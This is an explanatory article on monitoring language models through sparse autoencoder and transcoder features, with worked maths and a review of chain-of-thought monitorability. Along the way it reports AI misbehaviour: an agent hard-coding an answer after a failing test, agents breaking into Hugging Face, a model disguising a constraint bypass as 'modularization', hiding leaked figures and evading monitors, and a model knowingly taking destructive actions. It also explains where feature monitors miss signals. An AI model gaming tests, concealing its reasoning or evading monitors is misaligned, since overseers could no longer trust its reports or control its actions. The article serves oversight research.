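# Monitoring language models through sparse autoencoder and transcoder features

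## What can be read from inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time, computing many intermediate numbers that its users never see. To monitor the model through these numbers, a developer trains a second network, either a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, to rewrite them as a short list of active "features". A person can name many of these features; one might stand for failing software tests, another for French text. A program then tracks the features while the model reasons or acts, and alerts someone when they look worrying. The method comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what trained networks compute. Its main users are developers who run AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a command line or a browser over many steps and can do real damage before anyone reads the logs.

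### One token through one layer

Before a language model processes a text, a program splits it into tokens, which can be common words, pieces of rarer words, or punctuation marks. In the text "She sat on the river bank", the last token is "bank". The model looks up a vector for this token, a list of numbers learned in training, which might have 4,096 entries in a mid-sized model. At this point the vector is the same whether "bank" means the side of a river or a financial institution.

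This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers, often several dozen. Each layer adds to the stream twice, first through attention. Attention compares the token's vector with the vectors of the earlier tokens, gives each of them a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of their information to the stream. Attention is the only step in the layer that moves information between tokens, and in a model that writes text, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. In the example, attention at "bank" would probably give "river" a large weight, and the stream at "bank" would then carry some information about water.

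The second addition comes from the MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a grid of learned weights to get a longer list of numbers, often about four times as long, pushes the negative ones to zero or close to it, and multiplies by a second grid to get back to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the layer's neurons. Leaving out some rescaling, the whole layer comes to two lines:

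x′ = x + Attention(x, earlier tokens)

x″ = x′ + W_out · σ(W_in · x′ + b)

Here x is the stream as it enters the layer, W_in and W_out are the two grids, b is a learned list of offsets, σ is the function that suppresses negative numbers, and x″ is what the next layer receives. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

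An activation is the vector of numbers that a model holds at one layer for one token, so x′ and x″ are both activations. The model has to compute activations anyway, so whoever runs it can record them with little extra computation. A customer who only sends text to a company's model and gets text back has no access to them. This kind of monitoring is therefore available to developers and to people who work with models whose weights anyone can download.

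### Why single neurons are hard to read

Researchers who tried to read activations one neuron at a time, by recording what makes each neuron fire, repeatedly found neurons that respond to unrelated things, which they call polysemanticity. A single neuron might have high values on legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script. A monitor that used this neuron to detect work on DNA would also flag contracts.

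The usual explanation is superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied using deliberately tiny networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). On this account, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping directions, each of which is a pattern across many neurons that stands for one concept.

A model with two neurons can represent three concepts by spacing their directions 120 degrees apart, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). Each concept's reading is the dot product of the activation and the concept's direction, with negative values set to zero. If only A is present, the activation is (1, 0), so A correctly reads as 1 and the others as 0. If A and B are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and each reads as 0.5, half its true strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel and they all read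 as 0. This arrangement works well as long as the concepts seldom occur together, which is true of most concepts in most text. It also explains why some neurons can't be interpreted individually, since the first neuron's value here depends on all three concepts.

A space with thousands of dimensions, one for each neuron, has far more directions that are nearly perpendicular than exactly perpendicular, and the nearly perpendicular ones interfere with each other only a little. If superposition is the right account, a monitor should look for these directions and ignore the neurons. However, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire has argued that most neurons in modern models are readable. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi calls this claim important and in some ways overstated.

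### The feature stream

A feature is a direction that a sparse autoencoder or transcoder has learned. It has a value at each token, which is usually zero. The full set of features is the dictionary. A dictionary may contain tens of thousands of features, of which a few dozen might be active on a given token. L0 is the average number of features active per token.

Recording the feature values at each token gives a table called the feature stream, with a row for each token and a column for each feature. The invented fragment below shows four columns while a coding agent writes "The test fails, so return 42".

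| Token | Failing tests | Answer typed in, not calculated | Being graded | French text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| test | 2.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| fails | 6.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| , | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| so | 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 0 |
| return | 0 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 42 | 0 | 7.9 | 0 | 0 |

The first column adds little, since the text already shows that a test has failed. The reason to build the table is the column for being graded, because that feature is active just as the agent decides to type in the answer, even though the agent has written nothing about a grader. If the feature's label is wrong, however, that row would be misleading.

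### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A monitor is a procedure that gives a trajectory a score and flags it when the score passes a threshold. The trajectory is the sequence of tokens, steps and tool calls by which a model gets from a task to an answer or action. The score might come from a feature stream, from a second language model that reads the text, or from a linear probe, a classifier that scores a weighted sum of an activation's entries. The same arithmetic applies to all of them. Suppose a monitor sees 1,000 trajectories, 20 of which contain misbehaviour:

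| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of bad trajectories that the monitor flags, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless trajectories that it flags, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. Even at these rates, three out of four flags are false alarms, and the proportion rises as misbehaviour gets rarer. If one trajectory in 10,000 were bad, the same monitor would catch 80 of the 100 bad ones in a million trajectories and raise about 50,000 false alarms.

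Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, so one pair of rates describes a monitor at only one threshold. To compare monitors across all thresholds, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad trajectory scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two bad trajectories score 0.9 and 0.6 and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the bad one scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC is useful for ranking methods but a poor guide to whether a monitor is usable in practice, because a monitor with a high AUROC can still miss most bad trajectories when the threshold is strict enough to keep false alarms tolerable.

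### Why look inside when the model writes out its reasoning?

Current models write a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning before the answer, which another model can read. Monitoring this text is a strong rival to any method built on activations. One pass through the layers allows only a limited number of computation steps, so for a longer calculation the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Part of the computation is therefore in the text. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, recall that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI said a chain-of-thought monitor would likely have caught them if it had been running.

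Davies and Bearman list five conditions for monitoring a model through its chain of thought. The chain of thought has to exist and the model has to need it for complex reasoning; people have to be able to read it; it has to match the model's actual computation; the monitor has to detect the harm; and the text has to add information that the model's actions don't already reveal. Recent models make the first condition harder to meet.

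The most detailed evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model in September. OpenAI gave Astra tasks, then had an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, act as a monitor and answer a question about what Astra had done. In some tasks the testers planted a hint, and the monitor had to say whether the hint had changed Astra's answer. In others it had to identify the steps Astra had taken, or say whether Astra had cheated on a piece of code. Along with the task, the monitor saw only the chain of thought, only the actions, or everything. The measure was g-mean², which is recall multiplied by the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly does not flag. (The monitor in the table of counts would score 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76.) By this measure, Astra's chain of thought was less monitorable than Sol's at most lengths.

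Most of the drop occurs because Astra writes shorter chains of thought and more often leaves them empty or nearly so, so the evidence is missing. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length. It remained on a test of destructive actions and on one set of health queries, where the planted change shifted Astra's answers while the written reasoning gave a rationale that seemed unrelated to the change. When Astra got around the rules of an impossible coding task, it also often described the trick as ordinary modularization, whereas Sol tended to describe it openly as bypassing the constraint.

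Astra's actions, however, were easier to judge than Sol's. This is only limited reassurance, because one of the gains came from a test in which both models leaked the same confidential figures and Astra just hid them in more conspicuous places. A monitor with access to everything also still did worse on Astra than on Sol at most output lengths.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra mathematics problems to solve without any written reasoning. It then estimated the model's time horizon, which expresses the difficulty of the problems a model can solve as the time a person would need for them. OpenAI reports a time horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. A model that can solve problems that would take a person half an hour, without writing anything down, has less need to write down any plan that it conceals. Davies and Bearman cite press reports that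 Astra may be a "looped transformer", which sends each token through the same layers several times and so does more computation per token, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

Astra was also better than Sol at evading monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary from the same day, describes the monitorability findings as based largely on such adversarial tests. This understates the findings, because the short and empty chains of thought appeared when nobody had asked the model to hide anything. OpenAI's better argument is that Astra violates security and safety restrictions less often than Sol did, so it may be better behaved despite being harder to monitor. Even so, OpenAI says it is investigating alternatives, including activation monitoring.

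Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 to organisations that apply for access. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) notes that the model voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model. In a December post, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into the chain of thought. He gives this as a reason to speed up work on monitors that read activations. Lindsey's team builds such tools, so it has a stake in the conclusion. Still, Anthropic's June 2026 system card for the earlier Mythos 5 had already given some idea of what these monitors could add. It reported that the model did not always verbalize its awareness of being tested,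 and that analyses of its internals indicated it knew some of its destructive actions were transgressive while it carried them out.

Google DeepMind calls its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, harder to monitor than its predecessors, though still legible. Davies and Bearman point out that developers mostly rely on private tests of their own models, which outsiders can hardly replicate or compare. It seems fairly clear that newer models are becoming harder to monitor, but much less clear by how much.

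None of this shows that the reasoning models write down is false. A monitor can fail on an honest text because the text is hard to judge. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with security reviews of code in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They call a step of reasoning faithful when its content reflects the computation that produces the output. To test for this in DeepSeek-14B, an open-weight reasoning model, they found a direction in its activations that tracked whether the model had identified a vulnerability, then held the activations fixed along that direction while the model worked. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is weak evidence (p = 0.051), and the researchers claim only partial support for faithfulness, but it suggests that the stated step had some connection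 with the answer.

A jury of three OpenAI models then graded each case, given the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer. The jury matched the human grade in 42% of cases, while always giving the most common grade would have matched it in 53%. In one case, DeepSeek wrote that null characters inside a text would make a program write past the end of its memory. The jury accepted this unanimously, though the functions involved all stop at the same null character and both human reviewers rejected the claim. The jury had all the relevant material but was not good enough at reading code to grade it reliably.

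In the same experiments, Li and colleagues trained linear probes to detect from the activations whether particular reasoning steps were present. The probes reached AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.98, but classifiers that saw only the written text did about as well. The researchers had recorded the activations while the model reread its own reasoning, so a probe could score highly just by picking up the words in the text. High probe scores therefore don't establish that activations reveal more than the text does.

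## Decomposing activations with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies the columns of the feature stream. It has two layers, an encoder that turns an activation into feature values and a decoder that approximately rebuilds the activation from those values. To train one, a developer records millions or billions of activations as the language model processes ordinary text, without changing the model. Nobody labels the activations or lists the concepts to look for. Training optimizes the SAE only to rebuild each activation accurately and with few features. Developers hope that the directions the SAE learns are the ones the language model uses for its concepts.

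### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let x be an activation with D entries, and let the dictionary have F features, where F is usually several times D or more. Each feature i has an encoder row e_i, which detects it, and a decoder direction d_i, which writes it back. Both are learned vectors with D entries. For each activation, the SAE computes:

z_i = e_i · x + b_i

f = S(z)

x̂ = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_F d_F + c

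ε = x − x̂

The first line gives the feature's pre-activation z_i, which is the dot product of the feature's row with the activation, plus a learned offset b_i. It is high when the activation points roughly along the row. The sparsifying step S sets most of the F pre-activations to zero. Its output for feature i is the feature's value f_i, which goes into the feature stream. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its value and adds the results to a learned vector c, which is the same for every token. The sum is the reconstruction x̂. The difference between the activation and x̂ is the reconstruction error ε, and a monitor that reads only features can't detect anything in it.

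Training adjusts the rows, directions and offsets to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · P(f)

The first term is the squared error, the sum of the squared entries of ε. P is a penalty that grows as more features become active, and a larger λ leads to fewer active features but more error. The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the activations, so *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) first rescales them to an average squared length of D.

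Neither term of the loss measures whether a person can understand the features. Without the sparsity penalty, an SAE could rebuild every activation perfectly by giving each entry two features, one for positive values and one for negative, which would be no easier to read than the activation itself. At the other extreme, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an infinitely wide dictionary could rebuild any activation with a single feature, by having a direction for every possible activation. Useful dictionaries lie between these extremes, and a developer can't find them from the loss alone.

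### One activation, three features

Suppose D is 2 and F is 3, the encoder rows are the same as the decoder directions, and all offsets are zero. The activation is (1.2, 1.6).

| Feature | Direction | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1.6 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2.0 |

If the sparsifying step keeps only the largest pre-activation, the decoder computes 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and rebuilds the activation exactly. If it keeps all three, the result is (2.4, 3.2), twice the original, and the squared error is 4, the same as if the decoder had output the zero vector. This happens because the directions overlap, so features 1 and 2 together add the same vector that feature 3 has already contributed. When feature 3 accounts for the activation, the sparsifying step must therefore set the other two to zero, however high their pre-activations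 are.

Features 1 and 2 together would also rebuild the activation exactly, since 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6). The squared error is zero either way, so only the preference for fewer features favours feature 3. Suppose feature 1 stands for "red", feature 2 for "triangle" and feature 3 for "red triangle". A monitor on the "red" feature would read zero on a red triangle, even though the activation extends 1.2 along that direction. A zero shows that the SAE did not use the feature to rebuild the activation, which is weaker evidence of the concept's absence than it looks.

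### L1 and the shrinkage of values

The first SAEs for language models used ReLU as the sparsifying step, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Their penalty was L1, the sum of the feature values. Without a further constraint, the SAE could lower this penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every feature value and doubling the length of every decoder direction. The early SAEs prevented this by fixing the length of every decoder direction at 1. Templeton and colleagues instead multiply each value in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. Penalising L0, the number of active features, would be more direct, but L0 stays the same when a value changes slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training.

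L1 penalizes a feature's strength as well as its presence, and this distorts the values. Suppose only feature 3 is active, with a true value of 2, and λ is 0.4. If the autoencoder gives it a value f, the loss is (2 − f)² + 0.4f, which is lowest at f = 1.8. The squared error there is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.72, for a total of 0.76, compared with 0.80 at f = 2. When a single feature with a direction of length 1 is active, L1 lowers its value by λ/2, or to zero if its true strength is below λ/2.

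Gao and colleagues measured this shrinkage in trained SAEs by keeping the set of active features fixed and searching for the values that best reconstructed the activation. In SAEs trained with L1, these values were higher on average than the encoder's. A developer who sets an alarm threshold using the shrunken values will mostly compensate for the shrinkage, so the shrinkage probably impairs monitoring only for weak signals, which lose the largest share of their strength or vanish.

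A related problem is that ReLU's cut-off is always at zero. An inactive feature often has a small positive pre-activation because its direction overlaps with those of other features. The encoder can learn a negative offset that pushes this value below zero, but the offset also lowers the feature's value when it is active. With offsets of −1.6 in the example, only feature 3 stays above zero, and its value falls from 2.0 to 0.4.

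### TopK and BatchTopK

Gao and colleagues used TopK, which keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. The developer chooses the number of active features directly, so the loss no longer needs the sparsity penalty that shrank their values. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives 32 to 150 as the usual range for k.

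The drawback is that every token gets the same number of features, k. A token that carries little information may get features it doesn't need, while a token that carries a lot loses useful ones. Gao and colleagues call the fixed number "likely suboptimal".

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, replace the limit of k features for each activation with an average of k across a batch. With their batches of 4,096 activations and k set to 32, training keeps the 131,072 largest pre-activations in the whole batch. In one of their SAEs, some activations used a single feature and others more than 80. Activations at the marker that opens a text, which carries almost no information, used very few.

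A monitor can't use the batch rule, because a token's feature values would depend on which unrelated texts were in the same batch. After training, the researchers therefore replace the rule with one fixed threshold for all features. They estimate this threshold by averaging the smallest value that the rule kept in each of several batches.

### JumpReLU

JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold θ_i. Pre-activations above the threshold pass through unchanged, and those below it become zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) trains these thresholds with an L0 penalty, which adds λ to the loss for each active feature, however strong the activation. In the simplest case, with one feature whose direction has length 1, activating it at strength f reduces the squared error by f². This lowers the total loss only when f is greater than √λ, which is 0.63 if λ is 0.4. Above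 that point, the penalty does not push the activation down.

The L0 penalty still has no slope for training to follow, and neither does the threshold. The researchers instead use the average loss over many activations, which changes smoothly as a threshold moves because a slightly higher threshold silences the feature in a few more cases. They estimate the slope of this average from the pre-activations that fall in a narrow window around the threshold. Each threshold then tends to settle where the extra error from silencing those borderline cases equals λ.

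The example activation comes out differently under each rule:

| Sparsifying step | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no offset | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | (2.4, 3.2) | 4.00 |
| ReLU, offsets of −1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | (0.24, 0.32) | 2.56 |
| TopK, k = 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds of 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 |

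TopK and JumpReLU give the same result here, but only with TopK does a feature's value depend on the other features' pre-activations. On the activation (1.2, 0), the pre-activations are 1.2, 0 and 0.72, so TopK with k = 1 gives feature 1 a value of 1.2. On (1.2, 1.6), feature 1's pre-activation is still 1.2, but TopK sets its value to 0 because the other two pre-activations are larger. In a real dictionary, a feature for deception could drop to zero at a token just because many other features, such as those for programming language syntax, are strong there.

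Under ReLU or JumpReLU, a feature's value on a given activation depends only on its own encoder row, offset and threshold. Any competition between features therefore has to be resolved during training, which stores the result in the weights. For instance, if feature 1 had the encoder row (1, −0.75), its pre-activation would be 1.2 on the first activation and 0 on the second, without any comparison with other features. A monitor that uses fifty features can therefore save compute by calculating only those fifty.

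This seems a good reason to prefer fixed thresholds for monitoring, and it doesn't rule out dictionaries trained with TopK. Gao and colleagues found that they could replace TopK with a fixed threshold after training, and that this made the reconstruction worse only when the average number of active features exceeded the k used in training.

Reconstruction accuracy is less useful for choosing between methods. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found JumpReLU at least as accurate as TopK on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model with nine billion parameters. Bussmann and colleagues found BatchTopK more accurate than JumpReLU on the smaller Gemma 2 2B, but replacing the model's activations with JumpReLU's reconstructions usually harmed its predictions less. Each team got the best reconstructions with its own method. Barez and colleagues add that more accurate reconstruction doesn't reliably improve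 results on practical tasks, and that two SAEs trained from different random starting points can have substantially different features. Few comparisons rigorously account for this variation.

Compared with some older designs, TopK and JumpReLU also produce more features that fire on over a tenth of all tokens, and such features tend to be harder to interpret. In tests by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000 features, or fewer than 80. But a monitor that included one by mistake would raise alarms constantly.

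*Priors in Time* (2025) shows that TopK and BatchTopK treat feature values at different tokens as independent. The loss does not encourage a feature to stay active across a sentence. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tries to change this by learning a separate timescale for each feature.

### Nested dictionaries

The preference for fewer features causes more trouble as dictionaries grow. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained a small dictionary on a model of children's stories and found a feature that responded to all female words, including names. When they trained a larger dictionary, a separate feature for "Lily" appeared, and the general feature stopped firing on that name. The "Lily" feature had absorbed the general feature's contribution, because training favors one active feature over two. In the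 same way, a monitor's "deception" feature could miss the kinds of deception that are common enough to have their own features.

Matryoshka SAEs order their features and train the early ones to reconstruct activations without the later ones. In their main experiment, Bussmann and colleagues used 65,536 features, with cut-offs at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The SAE makes five reconstructions of each activation, one from the features up to each cut-off, and the loss adds up the five squared errors. Early features stay general because they have to capture as much of the activation as they can on their own, while later ones can specialise.

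The two-dimensional example shows this effect when the first group contains features 1 and 2 and only the full dictionary includes feature 3. If feature 3 alone is active, the first group reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 4, while the full dictionary has an error of 0, for a total of 4. If features 1 and 2 are active instead, both errors are 0. As long as the limit allows two active features, the nested loss therefore favors features 1 and 2, reversing the earlier choice, and a monitor for "red" would now read 1.2.

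The researchers tested for absorption on Gemma 2 2B, using features for a word's first letter, with an average of 40 active features. The absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance in the activations, 70% instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. That tradeoff looks good for monitoring, where a missed case usually matters more than two percentage points of explained variance. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful features reappear in every training run.

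### From one-layer models to Claude 3 Sonnet

Barez and colleagues trace sparse decomposition to neuroscience, where researchers in the 1990s decomposed photographs of natural scenes into sparse combinations of basic patterns and found that the patterns resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex. The classical methods solve a separate optimisation problem for every signal, which is too slow for billions of activations. An SAE's encoder replaces this optimisation with one matrix multiplication and a cut-off.

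In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied SAEs to a one-layer transformer, and Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues applied them to other small language models. Both groups found features that were easier to interpret than neurons. It was not yet clear whether the method would work on a model that people actually used, since a much larger model might have needed a dictionary too large to train in practice.

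In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported training three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Some features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. Others responded to deception, power-seeking and security flaws in code. The researchers warned against drawing strong conclusions from these features, because a model can have a feature that represents lying even if it doesn't lie.

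All three SAEs were trained with an L1 penalty, had fewer than 300 active features on an average token and explained at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% may have remained in the reconstruction error. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they didn't fire once in a sample of ten million tokens, which left roughly 12 million in use.

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a TopK dictionary with 16 million features on GPT-4 and reduced the share of dead features to 7%, partly by starting each encoder row as a copy of its decoder direction and partly by adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct some of the remaining error. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. They also trained the dictionary on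 excerpts of just 64 tokens, which they suspected were too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour, and this limits its use for monitoring agents on long tasks.

Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope in July, an open set of more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2*, covers the Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. It also uses JumpReLU on every layer (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), and Google DeepMind (2025) lists Matryoshka training among the techniques used.

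Barez and colleagues report that JumpReLU and TopK are now the most common choices for models with one to ten billion parameters. Gemma Scope 2 is one of the main open resources for larger models. L1 is now used mostly as a baseline, which makes some published improvements look bigger than they are, because part of the measured gain comes simply from avoiding the shrinkage that L1 causes.

### Choosing a layer and a width

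An SAE decomposes activations from one place in the model, so the developer must choose where. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream in the middle of the model. The stream has fewer entries than the MLP layer has neurons, so the SAE needs less compute, and they expected the middle layers to contain the most abstract features. Gao and colleagues placed theirs five sixths of the way through GPT-4, before the activations become specialised for predicting the next token. A monitor for intentions or deception probably belongs somewhere in this range, since activations in the earliest layers remain close to the words themselves. Barez and colleagues recommend a transcoder for the output of an MLP layer.

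Width, the number of features in the dictionary, is harder to choose. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) includes measurements of JumpReLU SAEs of three widths on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The last column gives the increase in the model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

| Features | Active per token | Squared error | Features that fired in the test | Increase in prediction loss |
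|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 38 | 2.62 | 75.9% | 0.365 |
| 16,384 | 38 | 2.30 | 52.2% | 0.280 |
| 65,536 | 36 | 2.15 | 27.0% | 0.241 |
| 4,096 | 75 | 1.98 | 87.9% | 0.221 |

Making the dictionary 16 times wider reduced the squared error by 18% and raised the number of features that fired at all from about 3,100 to 17,700. Doubling the number of active features per token in the narrowest dictionary reduced the error by 24%. Adding active features is therefore the more efficient way to improve accuracy, but doubling them also doubles the number of features someone has to interpret for each token.

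The better argument for a wide dictionary is that it has room for rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is in text, the larger the dictionary must be to have a feature for it. An agent tampering with its own tests is presumably rare in ordinary text, so a narrow dictionary may have no feature for it. But Bussmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which only about a third of the features in a dictionary twice the size of another represented new concepts, while the rest divided up concepts that the smaller one already had.

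Barez and colleagues suggest dictionaries of four to eight times D for middle layers, and note that small ones can be preferable for monitoring because they take less compute to run. Many published dictionaries are far wider. The widest in the table, trained on Gemma 2 2B (D = 2,304), is 28 times D. Before nested dictionaries, the usual advice was to train several widths and test each one, which takes a lot of compute. A Matryoshka SAE provides several widths in a single training run, so a developer who needs both a general "deception" feature and a specific one for faked test results is more likely to find both in the same dictionary.

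## Decomposing a layer's computation with a transcoder

An SAE shows what an activation contains, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE, but it takes an MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output. An active transcoder feature therefore stands for a step of computation, in which the layer responds to a pattern in its input by adding a vector to the residual stream.

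### The equations and the loss

Let x′ be the stream as it enters the MLP layer, and MLP(x′) the vector that the layer adds to it. The other symbols mean the same as for the SAE:

z_i = e_i · x′ + b_i

f = S(z)

m̂ = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_F d_F + c

ε = MLP(x′) − m̂

L = ‖MLP(x′) − m̂‖² + λ · P(f)

A transcoder differs from an SAE only in its target, which is MLP(x′) instead of x′ itself. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) used ReLU for S and the L1 penalty for P. Newer transcoders mostly use TopK or JumpReLU, for the same reasons as SAEs.

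Suppose a model's residual stream has two entries, one for "the test failed" and one for "look for a shortcut". On some token, an MLP layer receives (2, 0) and outputs (0, 3). An SAE on the input would have a failed-test feature with a value of 2, and an SAE on the output would have a shortcut feature with a value of 3, but neither would show that the layer links the two. A transcoder can represent this link with one feature, whose encoder row is (1, 0) and whose decoder direction is (0, 1.5). On this token, the feature's value is 2 and its output is 2 × (0, 1.5) = (0, 3), so it represents the step from a failed test to a shortcut.

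The drawback is that a transcoder isn't trained to capture patterns that its layer ignores. For example, the residual stream might contain information that the model is being graded, but the layer might not use it. An SAE trained on the stream at that point could have a feature for being graded, but a transcoder for that layer probably wouldn't.

### How one feature drives another

Someone who finds a worrying feature will want to know what activates it. With SAEs before and after an MLP layer, thousands of neurons lie between the two sets of features, each with its own nonlinearity. A researcher can measure how much an earlier feature affects a later one on a particular text, but the effect may be different on another text. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of an early feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one input. The measurement doesn't show whether Polish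 surnames always activate the later feature, or whether English surnames would too.

Transcoders simplify this because each layer adds its output to the stream. The stream that reaches a later layer is a sum, and one of its terms is f_i d_i, the contribution of feature i. A later feature j takes the dot product of the whole sum with its own encoder row e′_j. The direct contribution of feature i to the pre-activation of feature j on the same token is therefore:

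f_i × (d_i · e′_j)

The first factor, the value of feature i, depends on the text. The second is a product of learned weights, so it is the same for every text and a developer can calculate it before running the model. If the later feature's row is (0.6, 0.8), the shortcut feature above has a fixed link to it of 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. The shortcut feature then contributes 2.4 when its value is 2 and 0.6 when its value is 0.5.

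A large link doesn't guarantee that the later feature will fire. Other features may cancel the contribution, and two strongly linked features may never be active on the same token. The formula leaves out indirect effects through the layers in between, as well as the rescaling that real models apply to the stream before each layer. It also omits the transcoder's reconstruction error, which feeds into later layers.

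The same arithmetic can be used to multiply each token's embedding by a feature's encoder row, which gives the direct effect of every token in the vocabulary on that feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues got the highest scores for "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests a feature for mostly Polish surnames. This lets a developer check a label without finding texts that activate the feature, which would be valuable for rare misbehaviour. It probably works best in early layers, because later ones respond more to the output of previous layers than to the tokens.

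### The first comparison with SAEs

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on GPT-2 small (about 120 million parameters), Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They compared the two on the number of active features per token and the increase in the model's prediction loss when the transcoder replaced the MLP layer. They found transcoders at least on par with SAEs on both measures.

They also mixed 50 random transcoder features with 50 random SAE features from layer 15 of Pythia-410M and judged each one without knowing its origin. They found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable, which is too small a difference to matter. However, 16 of the interpretable SAE features fired on a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the transcoder features. Such features are of little use to a monitor, which already has access to the tokens.

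These results made transcoders a serious alternative in 2024, but they come from small models and L1 training, so they are weak evidence about which method works better today. Transcoder features have also scored higher than SAE features in later automated tests of interpretability.

### Skip and cross-layer transcoders

A skip transcoder adds a linear map from the layer's input straight to its predicted output:

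m̂ = f_1 d_1 + … + f_F d_F + W_skip · x′ + c

The linear map W_skip handles the roughly linear part of the layer's behaviour, so the features can represent the rest and reconstruction improves for the same number of active features. It adds only one D × D weight matrix. But W_skip acts on every token and has no features, so a monitor that reads features misses the computation that passes through it. A low reconstruction error may therefore make the features seem to cover more of the layer's computation than they do.

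A cross-layer transcoder covers all the MLP layers at once. Each feature reads the stream at one layer, k, but has a separate decoder direction for that layer and for every later one. The predicted output of layer l is the sum of contributions from features at that layer and all earlier ones:

m̂_l = Σ_{k ≤ l} Σ_i f_{k,i} · d_{k→l,i} + c_l

If five successive layers all strengthen the same concept, per-layer transcoders may need five features for it, while a cross-layer transcoder can use one. This shortens the feature stream and simplifies attribution graphs, which is why Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders for their graphs in 2025.

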